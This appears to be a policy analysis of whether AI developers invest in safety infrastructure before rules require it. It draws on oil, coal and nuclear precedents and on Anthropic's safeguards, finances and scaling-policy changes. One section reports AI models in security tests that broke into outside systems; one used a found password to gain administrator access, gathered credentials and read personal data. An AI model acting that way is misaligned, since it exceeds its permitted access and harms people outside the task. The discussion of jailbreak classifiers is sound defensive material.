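Oil, coal and nuclear companies have sometimes had to decide, before the rules were finished, whether to pay for equipment that mainly prevents or cleans up harm. An AI developer's decision is closer to theirs than to that of a seabed miner, which spends money to get metal it can sell. Four oil companies committed $1 billion to such equipment while they could not drill new deepwater wells and before their regulator had settled what it would require. Coal plants that could keep running without new equipment were more likely to wait for the courts. A group of nuclear utilities obtained a licence for a storage facility but never built it.

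### A billion dollars to cap the next well

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and left oil pouring from the seabed nearly a mile underwater. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well, had failed. BP sent robots to close the valves, lowered a dome over the leak and pumped heavy mud into the well, but the oil kept flowing. On 28 May, the government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Companies that served the rigs sued, and a federal judge blocked the suspension on 22 June.

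Interior Secretary Ken Salazar tried again on 12 July with a suspension that would last until 30 November. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) gives three reasons: nobody yet knew what had caused the accident, the industry could not contain a deepwater blowout, and the ships needed to clean up a second spill were busy with the first. Salazar wanted workable containment plans before new drilling began, though he accepted that it might resume before companies had built all the equipment. He considered publishing criteria that would let some drilling restart early, but rejected the idea because officials still had too many unanswered questions. Oil companies therefore knew which issues they had to address, but not what would satisfy officials.

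Nine days later ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a shared system for capturing oil from a blown-out well. According to ConocoPhillips' *New oil spill containment system to protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010), they committed $1 billion to its initial costs. Crews could start mobilising the system within 24 hours, and it would work in up to 10,000 feet of water and capture 100,000 barrels a day at first. McNulty (2010), in *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit*, reported that each company would contribute a quarter of the money and that other operators could join.

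The four companies founded a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company (2011), to own the system. The non-profit's timeline and notices from BOEMRE, then the offshore drilling regulator, give the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2010 | Second drilling suspension, with no criteria for early release |
| 15 July | BP caps its well |
| 21 July | Four companies pledge $1 billion |
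| 12 October | Salazar lifts the suspension |
| 14 October | Interim safety rule on well design and blowout preventers |
| 8 November | Official notice on containment equipment |
| 10 December | The four companies' non-profit comes into existence |
| 17 February 2011 | Interim containment system ready |
| 28 February | First deepwater permit under the new standards |

The pledge came 110 days before the November notice. In that notice, the regulator told operators it would check whether each had access to containment equipment and could deploy it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI to require compliance statements from deepwater producers*. The suspension ended in October, but the first permit took another four and a half months. When BOEMRE announced its sixth permit in late March, it counted permits from 17 February, the day the industry showed that it could handle a blowout. Apparently,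 a company without access to containment equipment could not resume drilling even after the suspension had formally ended.

The companies openly linked their plan to resuming drilling. *The Marine Well Containment System* (2010), a set of industry slides for the LSU Center for Energy Studies, describes the plan as aligned with what the administration and Congress expected before drilling could safely resume. In the trade press, Oilfield Technology's *Oil and gas consortium developing well blowout response measures* (2010), published the day after the pledge, suggested that drilling might restart before 30 November if the plan was accepted.

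A drilling halt makes the expense easy to justify. If a halt costs an oil company $2 million a day in idle rigs and delayed production, a founder's $250 million share would pay for itself by bringing drilling back 125 days sooner. By the end of March 2011, the organisation had ten members with equal shares, including BP. At about $100 million each, a share would pay for itself if drilling resumed 50 days sooner.

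The suspension was probably not the only motive. In June a House subcommittee had concluded that five major oil companies were no better prepared for a big spill than BP, and their executives had admitted to Congress that the industry could not stop a deepwater blowout effectively. A containment system was a visible answer to that criticism. Representative Edward Markey called the plan a positive step but said the companies must also invest in preventing blowouts, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010). The suspension left existing wells in production, so the companies were still earning money from the Gulf. A partial halt and pressure from Congress were enough to make them act.

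They also had a good idea of what to build. BP had capped its well six days before the announcement, after three months of attempts that failed or only partly worked, and the other companies had helped. The interim system was ready seven months after the pledge. An AI developer could not buy an SL5 data centre in seven months.

BOEMRE gave the first permit to Noble Energy, which was not one of the four founders (BOEMRE, 2011). Noble had contracted with a separate organisation, the Helix Well Containment Group, to use its capping stack, a heavy set of valves that crews lower onto a leaking well. Statoil, which received the sixth permit, had also contracted with Helix. The regulator had asked whether a company could contain the particular well it wanted to drill, and it accepted more than one way of doing so. This helped companies that could not afford their own system, but it also meant that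 the founders' $1 billion did not secure them the first permit. An AI developer that builds early to its own design runs the same risk, because a regulator may be just as satisfied with someone else's design.

### The spill fleet of 1990

The oil industry had pooled its safety equipment once before. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, an industry task force proposed a shared organisation to respond to spills. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in August 1990, required the owners of tankers and oil facilities to plan for a worst-case spill and show that they could call on enough private equipment to deal with it. Oil companies set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation at about the same time, which gave owners a way to meet this requirement. The industry started planning before the law, as it did in 2010, but the legal requirement then gave companies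 a reason to keep paying.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2010. In March, BP reported that it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day. The Department of the Interior found that by 5 July its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900 barrels a day. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, told Congress that regional response plans looked alike because they "call upon the same resources to respond". Claims Journal noted that much of the Marine Spill Response Corporation's available equipment was already in the Gulf. The Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to relax their response-time rules so that ships could leave other regions to help.

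Every company could truthfully say it had access to the fleet, provided no two needed it at once. Sharing made compliance cheap, but the rule did not make anyone buy enough ships for a disaster of this size. AI developers could have the same problem if they relied on one shared team to respond to break-ins. They buy many of their chips from the same supplier, so a single flaw could expose several developers in the same week.

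### Scrubbers in the states that sued

Coal plants provide better evidence about the effect of uncertainty, because a lawsuit made the future of one rule more doubtful in some states than in others. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes most of it from the smoke. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017), a working paper, assumes that a scrubber costs $319 per kilowatt of capacity. At that price, one for a 500-megawatt unit would cost about $160 million, most of which the owner could not recover. The owner can instead burn coal with less sulphur or buy more pollution permits. These options have higher annual costs, but the owner can stop using them at any time.

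In May 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule for power plants in the eastern United States. From January 2010, covered plants would have to surrender two permits for each ton of sulphur dioxide instead of one. Permits dated 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton, so a plant that cut its pollution early could save its permits for the stricter years or sell them.

Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the covered area, argued in court that the rule should not apply to them because their pollution did little harm to other states. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas. For more than three years, plants in these three states had less reason than plants elsewhere to expect to have to comply.

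Jackson Dorsey's final article, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), uses difference-in-differences to compare changes in pollution at plants in the three states with changes at other plants the rule covered. Plants in the three states invested in fewer scrubbers and similar devices, and cut their pollution by 13% less on average. After the court upheld the rule, many of them installed the equipment. The delay raised compliance costs by $124 million, which is small compared with the $1.8 billion a year the EPA expected the sulphur programme to cost.

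The April 2017 working paper gives more detail, though some of its estimates may have changed before publication. Among boilers without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009 than those in other covered states. There were only 54 such boilers in the three states. Their owners seem to have bought lower-sulphur coal while they waited for the ruling, though the statistical evidence for this is weak, and to have gone back to dirtier coal afterwards. In 2010, boilers in Florida and Texas became more likely than others to get a scrubber, and the time since the ruling was about how long one takes to install.

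The three states were different to begin with, which might explain the gap. About 40% of their boilers already had scrubbers in 2004, against 15% in the other covered states, so they had fewer easy improvements left to make. When Dorsey matched boilers by age, starting pollution, distance from the main source of low-sulphur coal and how the state regulated prices, the gap shrank by roughly a quarter. It also appeared among companies that ran plants both inside and outside the three states, so it was probably not due to managers in Texas or Florida who disliked scrubbers. Under an earlier sulphur rule that applied to everyone, plants in the three states had responded much like the rest.

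The study does not separate the option value of waiting from the effect of a lower average return. The lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply, so a scrubber was worth less on average even to an owner who could not wait. Suppose a scrubber costs 100 and saves its owner 130 if the rule applies but 60 if it doesn't. If the rule has a 50% chance of applying, the scrubber saves 95 on average, so nobody would build it before the ruling. If the chance is 80%, it saves 116 on average, a gain of 16, but an owner who waits and builds only if the rule is upheld can expect to gain 24. That owner delays only because of the chance to learn more. In both cases the owner would build after a ruling that upheld the rule, so the later catch-up fits either explanation.

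Waiting was sometimes the right choice. The working paper estimates that Minnesota's plants saved $81 million by holding off on scrubbers they turned out not to need. The total cost of the uncertainty is hard to estimate. Dorsey put it at $386 million in a January 2017 draft, $252 million in April, and finally $124 million.

Some power companies can recover the cost of a scrubber through regulated prices, while others sell at market prices, as AI developers do. In the working paper, the lawsuit held back pollution cuts about three times as much at plants that sold at market prices, all of them in Texas, as at plants with regulated prices.

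Plants elsewhere in the covered area acted before 2010. Sources in the sulphur programme cut their emissions by more than half between the rule's announcement and its start, even though other lawsuits threatened to overturn the rule. Owners knew what it would require, and they could save or sell unused permits. But the court had found other faults in the rule, and the replacement rule did not accept the old permits and limited trading between states, which contributed to a collapse in the old permits' price. A plant that had cut its pollution early still had a working scrubber, but its saved permits were worth much less than its owner had expected.

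Ending uncertainty about a rule helps investors, but whether it helps the public depends on how investors respond. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* estimates that coal plant owners at one point saw only a 43% chance that the government would enforce a later federal rule on toxic emissions. Settling the question early would have raised their profits by $1.39 billion. It would also have raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion, possibly because more plants would have stayed open.

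### A licence without a building

Private Fuel Storage was a consortium of eight electricity companies that wanted somewhere to keep spent fuel from their nuclear reactors. The federal government had promised to start taking the fuel in 1998 but had nowhere to put it. The consortium leased land from the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a Native American tribe with a reservation in Utah, and in 1997 applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to store up to 40,000 tonnes there in sealed casks. The Commission issued the licence in February 2006, almost nine years later.

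On paper, the licence gave the consortium what the seabed miners lacked, a right to do a specified thing in a specified place for 20 years, but it did not bind the rest of the government. The Interior Department still had to approve the lease and the use of public land to bring the casks to the site, and in September 2006 it refused both. A federal judge overturned the refusals in 2010 and told the department to reconsider. By then Utah had been fighting the project for more than a decade, and in December 2012 the consortium asked to give up its licence.

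The homeowner with the garage flat would be in the same position if she had a valid permit to rent it out but the flat stayed empty because the highways department wouldn't let guests use the lane.

Like the seabed miners, the utilities had left the largest expense until last, so when the project failed they lost only the smaller sum they had already spent. They would have liked a shared store, but they could go on selling electricity without one, and American reactors kept their spent fuel in casks on site instead. That made the store easier to give up than a deepwater drilling programme would have been.

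### The conditions that AI developers meet

The cases differ in four ways that seem to have mattered.

| | Well containment | Scrubbers in the three states | Private Fuel Storage | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the core business halted without the equipment? | Yes, for new deepwater wells | No | No | No |
| Could companies share the cost? | Yes, among ten | No, each boiler needed its own | Yes, among eight | For testing and design, but hardly for secure sites |
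| Did they know what to build? | Yes, from BP's working cap | Yes | Yes | Up to SL3; only partly for SL5 |
| Could another authority still block the benefit? | Little sign of it after October 2010 | Yes, the court | Yes, the Interior Department | Yes, several |
| What happened? | Built before the first permit | Often delayed until the ruling | Never built | Undecided |

The first condition probably matters most, and developers do not meet it. They can sell their models without an SL5 data centre, just as a Texan coal plant could sell electricity without a scrubber. A halt gives a company a reason to buy safety equipment only if the equipment will end the halt. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 halted part of Anthropic's business, but a secure site would probably not have ended the suspension. Salazar never published the standard that oil companies had to meet, but he said containment was one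 of his concerns, and the companies could work out what else he would require.

Developers partly meet the condition on sharing. Oil companies could share a containment system because it sits unused until a well blows out. A data centre is in use every day, so each developer needs its own, just as each boiler needs its own scrubber. But developers could jointly pay for work they would otherwise each have to do alone, such as producing a tested SL5 design, developing methods for vetting staff or setting up an organisation that evaluates dangerous models. Ten developers could split the cost of one design but would still need shielding for ten buildings, so sharing would lower engineering costs but leave most of the sunk cost unchanged.

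For SL3, a developer can follow RAND's published controls, and nothing in the cases suggests waiting for a law before starting. SL5 is harder. The draft standard covers walls and hardware in some detail, but nobody has tested a full-scale training site against a determined state, whereas the oil companies had just seen a cap hold on a real well.

On the last condition, developers look more like Private Fuel Storage. Even if Congress created a regulator that approved secure sites, the Commerce Department could still use its export control powers, the European Commission could still restrict a model in Europe, and a state might have its own rules. A licence that gave a developer only one regulator's approval would be worth less than its terms suggested.

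Three cases cannot show how often companies pay early. This section uses these three because each involved a large, well-documented decision, and an industry that quietly declined to buy safety equipment would have left far fewer records. The four conditions were also identified in hindsight, from cases with known outcomes, and three other cases might well have produced a different list.

The timing of the oil cases is also discouraging, because both times the industry built its shared equipment after a disaster had shown what was missing and turned the public and Congress against the industry. The containment equipment bought in 2011 could still catch the oil from the next blowout, but improving security after a theft would not recover the stolen model.

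## What have AI developers paid for so far?

Frontier developers have already adopted some protections that no law required, mainly by spending money on software and staff time and by delaying their own models. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published a technical account of its safeguards in 2025 and a prospectus for its stock market listing in autumn 2026. The prospectus is the stronger evidence because investors can sue a company if its prospectus misleads them. The technical account is weaker because it is the company's own description of its work, and its executives' promises are weaker still.

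### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The levels are Anthropic's own and differ from RAND's. Under the company's policy at the time, a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established whether Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor in tests of related skills.

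Anthropic had started preparing before it had those results. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need the protections, but it had improved on some of the same tests. Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to the next model whether or not they were needed, partly to have them ready in time and partly because it expected the first version to need fixing. The company therefore paid in advance. But the rule was its own, so it knew what the rule required and could change it later, unlike a developer waiting for Congress.

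About half of the work deals with misuse, mainly universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic runs separate language models, called classifiers, that scan users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To build them, the company described which uses are prohibited, borderline or clearly harmless, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

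A second set of monitors looks afterwards for harmful conversations that the classifiers missed. These monitors give better results but act too late to stop the conversations. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks, and works with specialist firms that watch public forums and black markets for new ones. It aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a jailbreak's discovery. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some scientific users, can apply for exemptions.

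The rest of the work protects the model weights against criminals and other non-state attackers. Two people must authorise certain actions, the company controls which software runs on employees' computers, and it limits how fast data can leave its network. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, and somebody would probably notice. These measures are much closer to SL3 than to SL5.

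Anthropic has published more about the work that went into its classifiers than about what they cost. It consulted weapons specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and the title of its research paper on the classifiers mentions thousands of hours of attempts to break them. Based on tests before launch, it expected the classifiers to add a "moderate" amount of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers cost the company $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. If classifiers made up a tenth of that, they would have cost about $240 million, or 1.5% of revenue.

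Little of this money is sunk. Anthropic said it might turn the measures off if it later found that a model did not need them, and the computing costs would then stop. If a regulator wanted the classifiers to cover different dangers, the company could retrain them on newly written examples. It could not recover the researchers' time, but it would keep what they had learned.

Anthropic also has a growing commercial reason to keep paying. The suspension of Fable apparently began with a way around one of its safeguards, so a developer that wants to keep selling must make its safeguards harder to bypass. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and to extend them to more uses if its models could help well-funded teams design new weapons. It also plans "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, but it treats such plans as public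 goals, not firm commitments.

Other developers also promise in their policies to protect model weights, but this doesn't prove that they have spent money on it. If Thiergart was right in 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, they had paid for some protection against theft but not for the expensive measures.

### Lost sales and unpublished budgets

Stricter enforcement can cost a developer more in lost customers than in computing. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its revenue for that period was $33.24 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from them while it investigates, then restricts or blocks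 them.

Only part of this is a safety matter. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) notes that the rule-breakers probably include rival AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to stop these rivals, but less reason to act quickly against a customer who pays well and whose misuse would mainly hurt other people. The company expects the share to fall as it improves enforcement, but admits it does not know how much revenue it will lose.

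Anthropic's total spending on safety is even harder to work out. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. That figure would include both safety research and the training of the next commercial model. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Any estimate of safety's share would be a guess and would depend on whether classifiers and ordinary computer security count as safety.

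### Pauses after accidents

Developers also delayed work for safety reasons during 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

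Anthropic had its own accidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The company ran the tests with an outside partner, and somebody left the test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable web access.

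One early model was given a task it could not complete. It kept trying, found a stored password, and used it to gain administrator access to an outside system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic told those affected and said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight or were working together.

Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company says that pause lasted several weeks. Losing about a month of practice can set a developer back against its competitors, but Anthropic could end the pause whenever it chose and had no building to write off.

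A properly isolated test environment, one of the five kinds of safety infrastructure, would probably have prevented these break-ins. Anthropic had seen the need for isolation, since it had told its partner to turn off web access, but it had apparently not paid for a system that would stay isolated if somebody made a mistake. As in the oil industry, the larger spending came after an accident, though the AI companies got their warning from accidents much smaller than the Deepwater Horizon.

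### Money promised to outsiders

A developer can also pay other organisations to do safety work, but Anthropic's prospectus contains more promises of such payments than actual payments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company committed $200 million to working with governments on the economic and social effects of AI. That money may fund useful research, but it will not pay for testing dangerous models or protecting data centres from theft.

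A much larger sum is in shares. Mint reports that Anthropic issued about 847 million of them, a stake of nearly 5%, to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $70 billion. One per cent of that, $700 million, would pay for a good deal of security research or a strong independent testing organisation. But Anthropic has so far only moved the shares to a company it controls, and it could use them for many other public purposes. Its seven founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their own shares eventually.

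### Hundreds of billions for computing power

Anthropic's largest commitments are for computers. Reuters, which had seen a confidential draft of the prospectus, reported on 29 September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. For about 80% of this, according to Reuters, Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity. CNA's republication of the story, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), gives the main terms.

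| Partner | Amount in the September draft | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
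| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

The first four amounts total $413.7 billion, or 80% of $518 billion, so the reported share is consistent with the contract terms.

The total has since grown. The public prospectus of 26 October blacked out the overall figure, and journalists' sums of the individual deals reached as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating this estimate as a fixed debt, because it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. An amended prospectus on 2 November gave an official figure of about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint reports $900.9 billion from a later version of the prospectus, with about half due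 through 2030.

The 80% share applies only to the September total. Some of the later growth came from contracts that Anthropic can cancel. Its possible spending with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary formerly called xAI, rose to $120.5 billion, and either side can cancel those contracts on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

Uncertain rules did not stop Anthropic from adding to these contracts after the government's directive in June. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft, for instance, rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in October. Nobody can tell what American law will require of an AI company in 2030, let alone in 2045, but Anthropic committed hundreds of billions of dollars because it expects customers to pay for what the computers produce.

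Uncertainty about AI rules in general is therefore not enough to stop a developer from making large, irreversible investments. Uncertainty about a particular security standard could still discourage it from buying shielding, which is harder to reuse than chips. But the lack of a private reward looks like the bigger obstacle. The extra $2 billion for an SL5 data centre in the earlier illustration equals about ten days of the payments that Anthropic owes over the next year, so the company could pay for it if it saw enough benefit.

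Some of the computing equipment is hard to reuse. A new company, financed by several banks and the investment firm Blackstone, will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises a report in *Fortune*, quotes a credit analyst who considers these chips harder to lease to others than Nvidia's because fewer customers use them. Broadcom therefore agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying, up to about $43 billion. A supplier will share the risk of a sunk investment to sell more chips, but shielding has no obvious supplier with that much to gain.

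### Why the contracts make a later pause costlier

Pausing training costs Anthropic more when it cannot cancel its computing contracts, because it still has to pay rent on the chips. The homeowner would have the same problem if she hired a cleaner for ten years at a fixed monthly fee. If she closed the flat for a month to replace a fire door, she would lose the guests' rent and still owe the cleaner.

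Anthropic's $69.8 billion of payments over 12 months comes to about $5.8 billion a month. In the first half of 2026, at least two-thirds of its computing went to training, research and internal use. If that share stays the same and the payments are spread evenly, a three-month halt to all this work would leave the company paying about $11.6 billion for chips it had meant to use. Giving notice on the SpaceXAI contracts would not help much, since the pause would be over by the time the notice period ended.

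During a pause in training, Anthropic could reduce the loss by using some of the chips to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the company manages all its computing power as one pool and that customers want more than it can supply. This would work only while demand is high and the models stay on the market. If the government suspended a leading model, as it did in June, Anthropic would both lose sales and have fewer uses for the chips.

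Falling sales could also raise Anthropic's borrowing costs. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

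An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that commitments on this scale, together with shareholder pressure for steady results, give Anthropic a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. The piece calls on the company to disclose whether its contracts would allow a safety pause without penalty, and calls for a federal licence with a power to halt training that no such contract could override.

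Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force them to resume training. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale brought in about $79 billion more, so it could clearly pay for a pause of several months. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But a promise made on a day of celebration is weak evidence that the company would choose to pause.

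*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The prospectus may understate what the founders would give up, because it has to persuade investors, but it also describes the business those investors paid for.

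### A delay that no accident forced

Most of the purchases described so far were modest in cost, easy to reuse or necessary for continued sales. One decision by Anthropic fits this pattern less well. According to the prospectus, the company delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

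No American regulator required the delay, and no accident seems to have forced it. The Indian Express treats it as separate from the break-ins during testing, and Anthropic did not report any theft or near-theft of its weights. In the press accounts, Anthropic gives no date for the delay, so an unreported scare remains possible. But the simplest reading is that Anthropic decided its protections were too weak for the model it was about to train and waited until they were better.

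The delay could have cost Anthropic a lot. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, a month's delay would cost the company about $570 million in revenue. Its rivals would also gain a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. The chips reserved for training could have served customers or run other experiments in the meantime, so the real loss was probably smaller than the length of the delay would imply.

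A developer will therefore sometimes make more than a modest sacrifice for security before any rule requires it. But protecting the weights also serves the developer's own business. The company's delay was like the homeowner waiting to open her flat until she had fitted a better lock, which protects her furniture as well as the neighbours. The delay is weaker evidence that a developer would pay for safety infrastructure like the fireproof wall.

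Anthropic could have shortened the delay by having the protections ready when the computers were. It will soon face the same choice about when to plan security for buildings, because it is moving from rented cloud services to dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. A company that commissions its own data centre can specify the walls, which it has little say over when it rents space in somebody else's. Broadcom's equipment under the new financing deal should begin to arrive in 2027, so Anthropic has to settle much of the design of any new sites before then, well before most of the bills in Congress could take effect.

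## Can voluntary commitments do the work of a licence?

If every frontier developer promised to build an SL5 data centre by 2029 and kept the promise, none would fall behind its rivals and no government would have to require it. Each would have made a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise about safety that no law obliges a company to make. Developers have made smaller such promises since 2023. They have kept some that cost little or helped their business. But Anthropic withdrew its most demanding one before the expensive part fell due, and OpenAI reportedly failed to keep one about computing power.

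### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that if a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would put stricter protections in place before going further. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

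Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global disaster. The second version of the promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act.

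Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and by July 2026 it had issued nine versions. Some of the changes eased requirements that it had just missed or was about to face. Anthropic (2026) admits in the version history on its website that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and says that it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the protections had to stop. It explained that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft. That may well be right, but a licence holder cannot usually change the terms of its licence in the month it has to meet them.

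### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that Anthropic would pause. It separated what the company planned to do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections stayed among the company's own plans. Security at about SL4, which Williams and Freund equate with the old policy's "ASL-4" standard, now appeared only as a recommendation to the industry.

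Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this had not yet happened, so it was preparing for a situation it expected.

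Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives two further reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). One is that the company could not meet its own deadlines. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, a model would cross thresholds that required protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or offering models only in very limited settings. The staff could try projects that were unlikely to work and would probably waste money, or they could make gradual improvements and hope that models took longer to cross the thresholds.

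Anthropic's announcement (2026) supports this point with RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. That is good evidence about SL5, but it doesn't show that SL4, the level in the new recommendations, was unachievable.

Karnofsky's other reason is that the old policy discouraged honest testing. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which Karnofsky thought would do the public little good. He reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

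The thresholds left plenty of room for such pressure. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. A long laboratory trial did not show that it was high either. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

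Any promise to build safety infrastructure would have a similar problem if it depended on the developer's own tests. A company that had to add $2 billion of protection to a data centre once its tests found a certain danger could save that money by interpreting the results optimistically.

Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, because the work required many departments to cooperate and the policy gave them a shared public goal. He is less sure that it helped security. The company put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its network, and he worries that routine improvements elsewhere suffered. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

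### What GovAI's commentators made of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps a response from regulators. They also thought that an actual pause would have been a believable warning, and that a report calling the danger unacceptable while the company carried on would not get the same reaction. Finally, they feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

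The reporting still depends largely on Anthropic. It sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its public risk reports. The February policy required an outside review only if a report both covered a "highly capable" model, a very high threshold, and left out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to ask for a review at other times.

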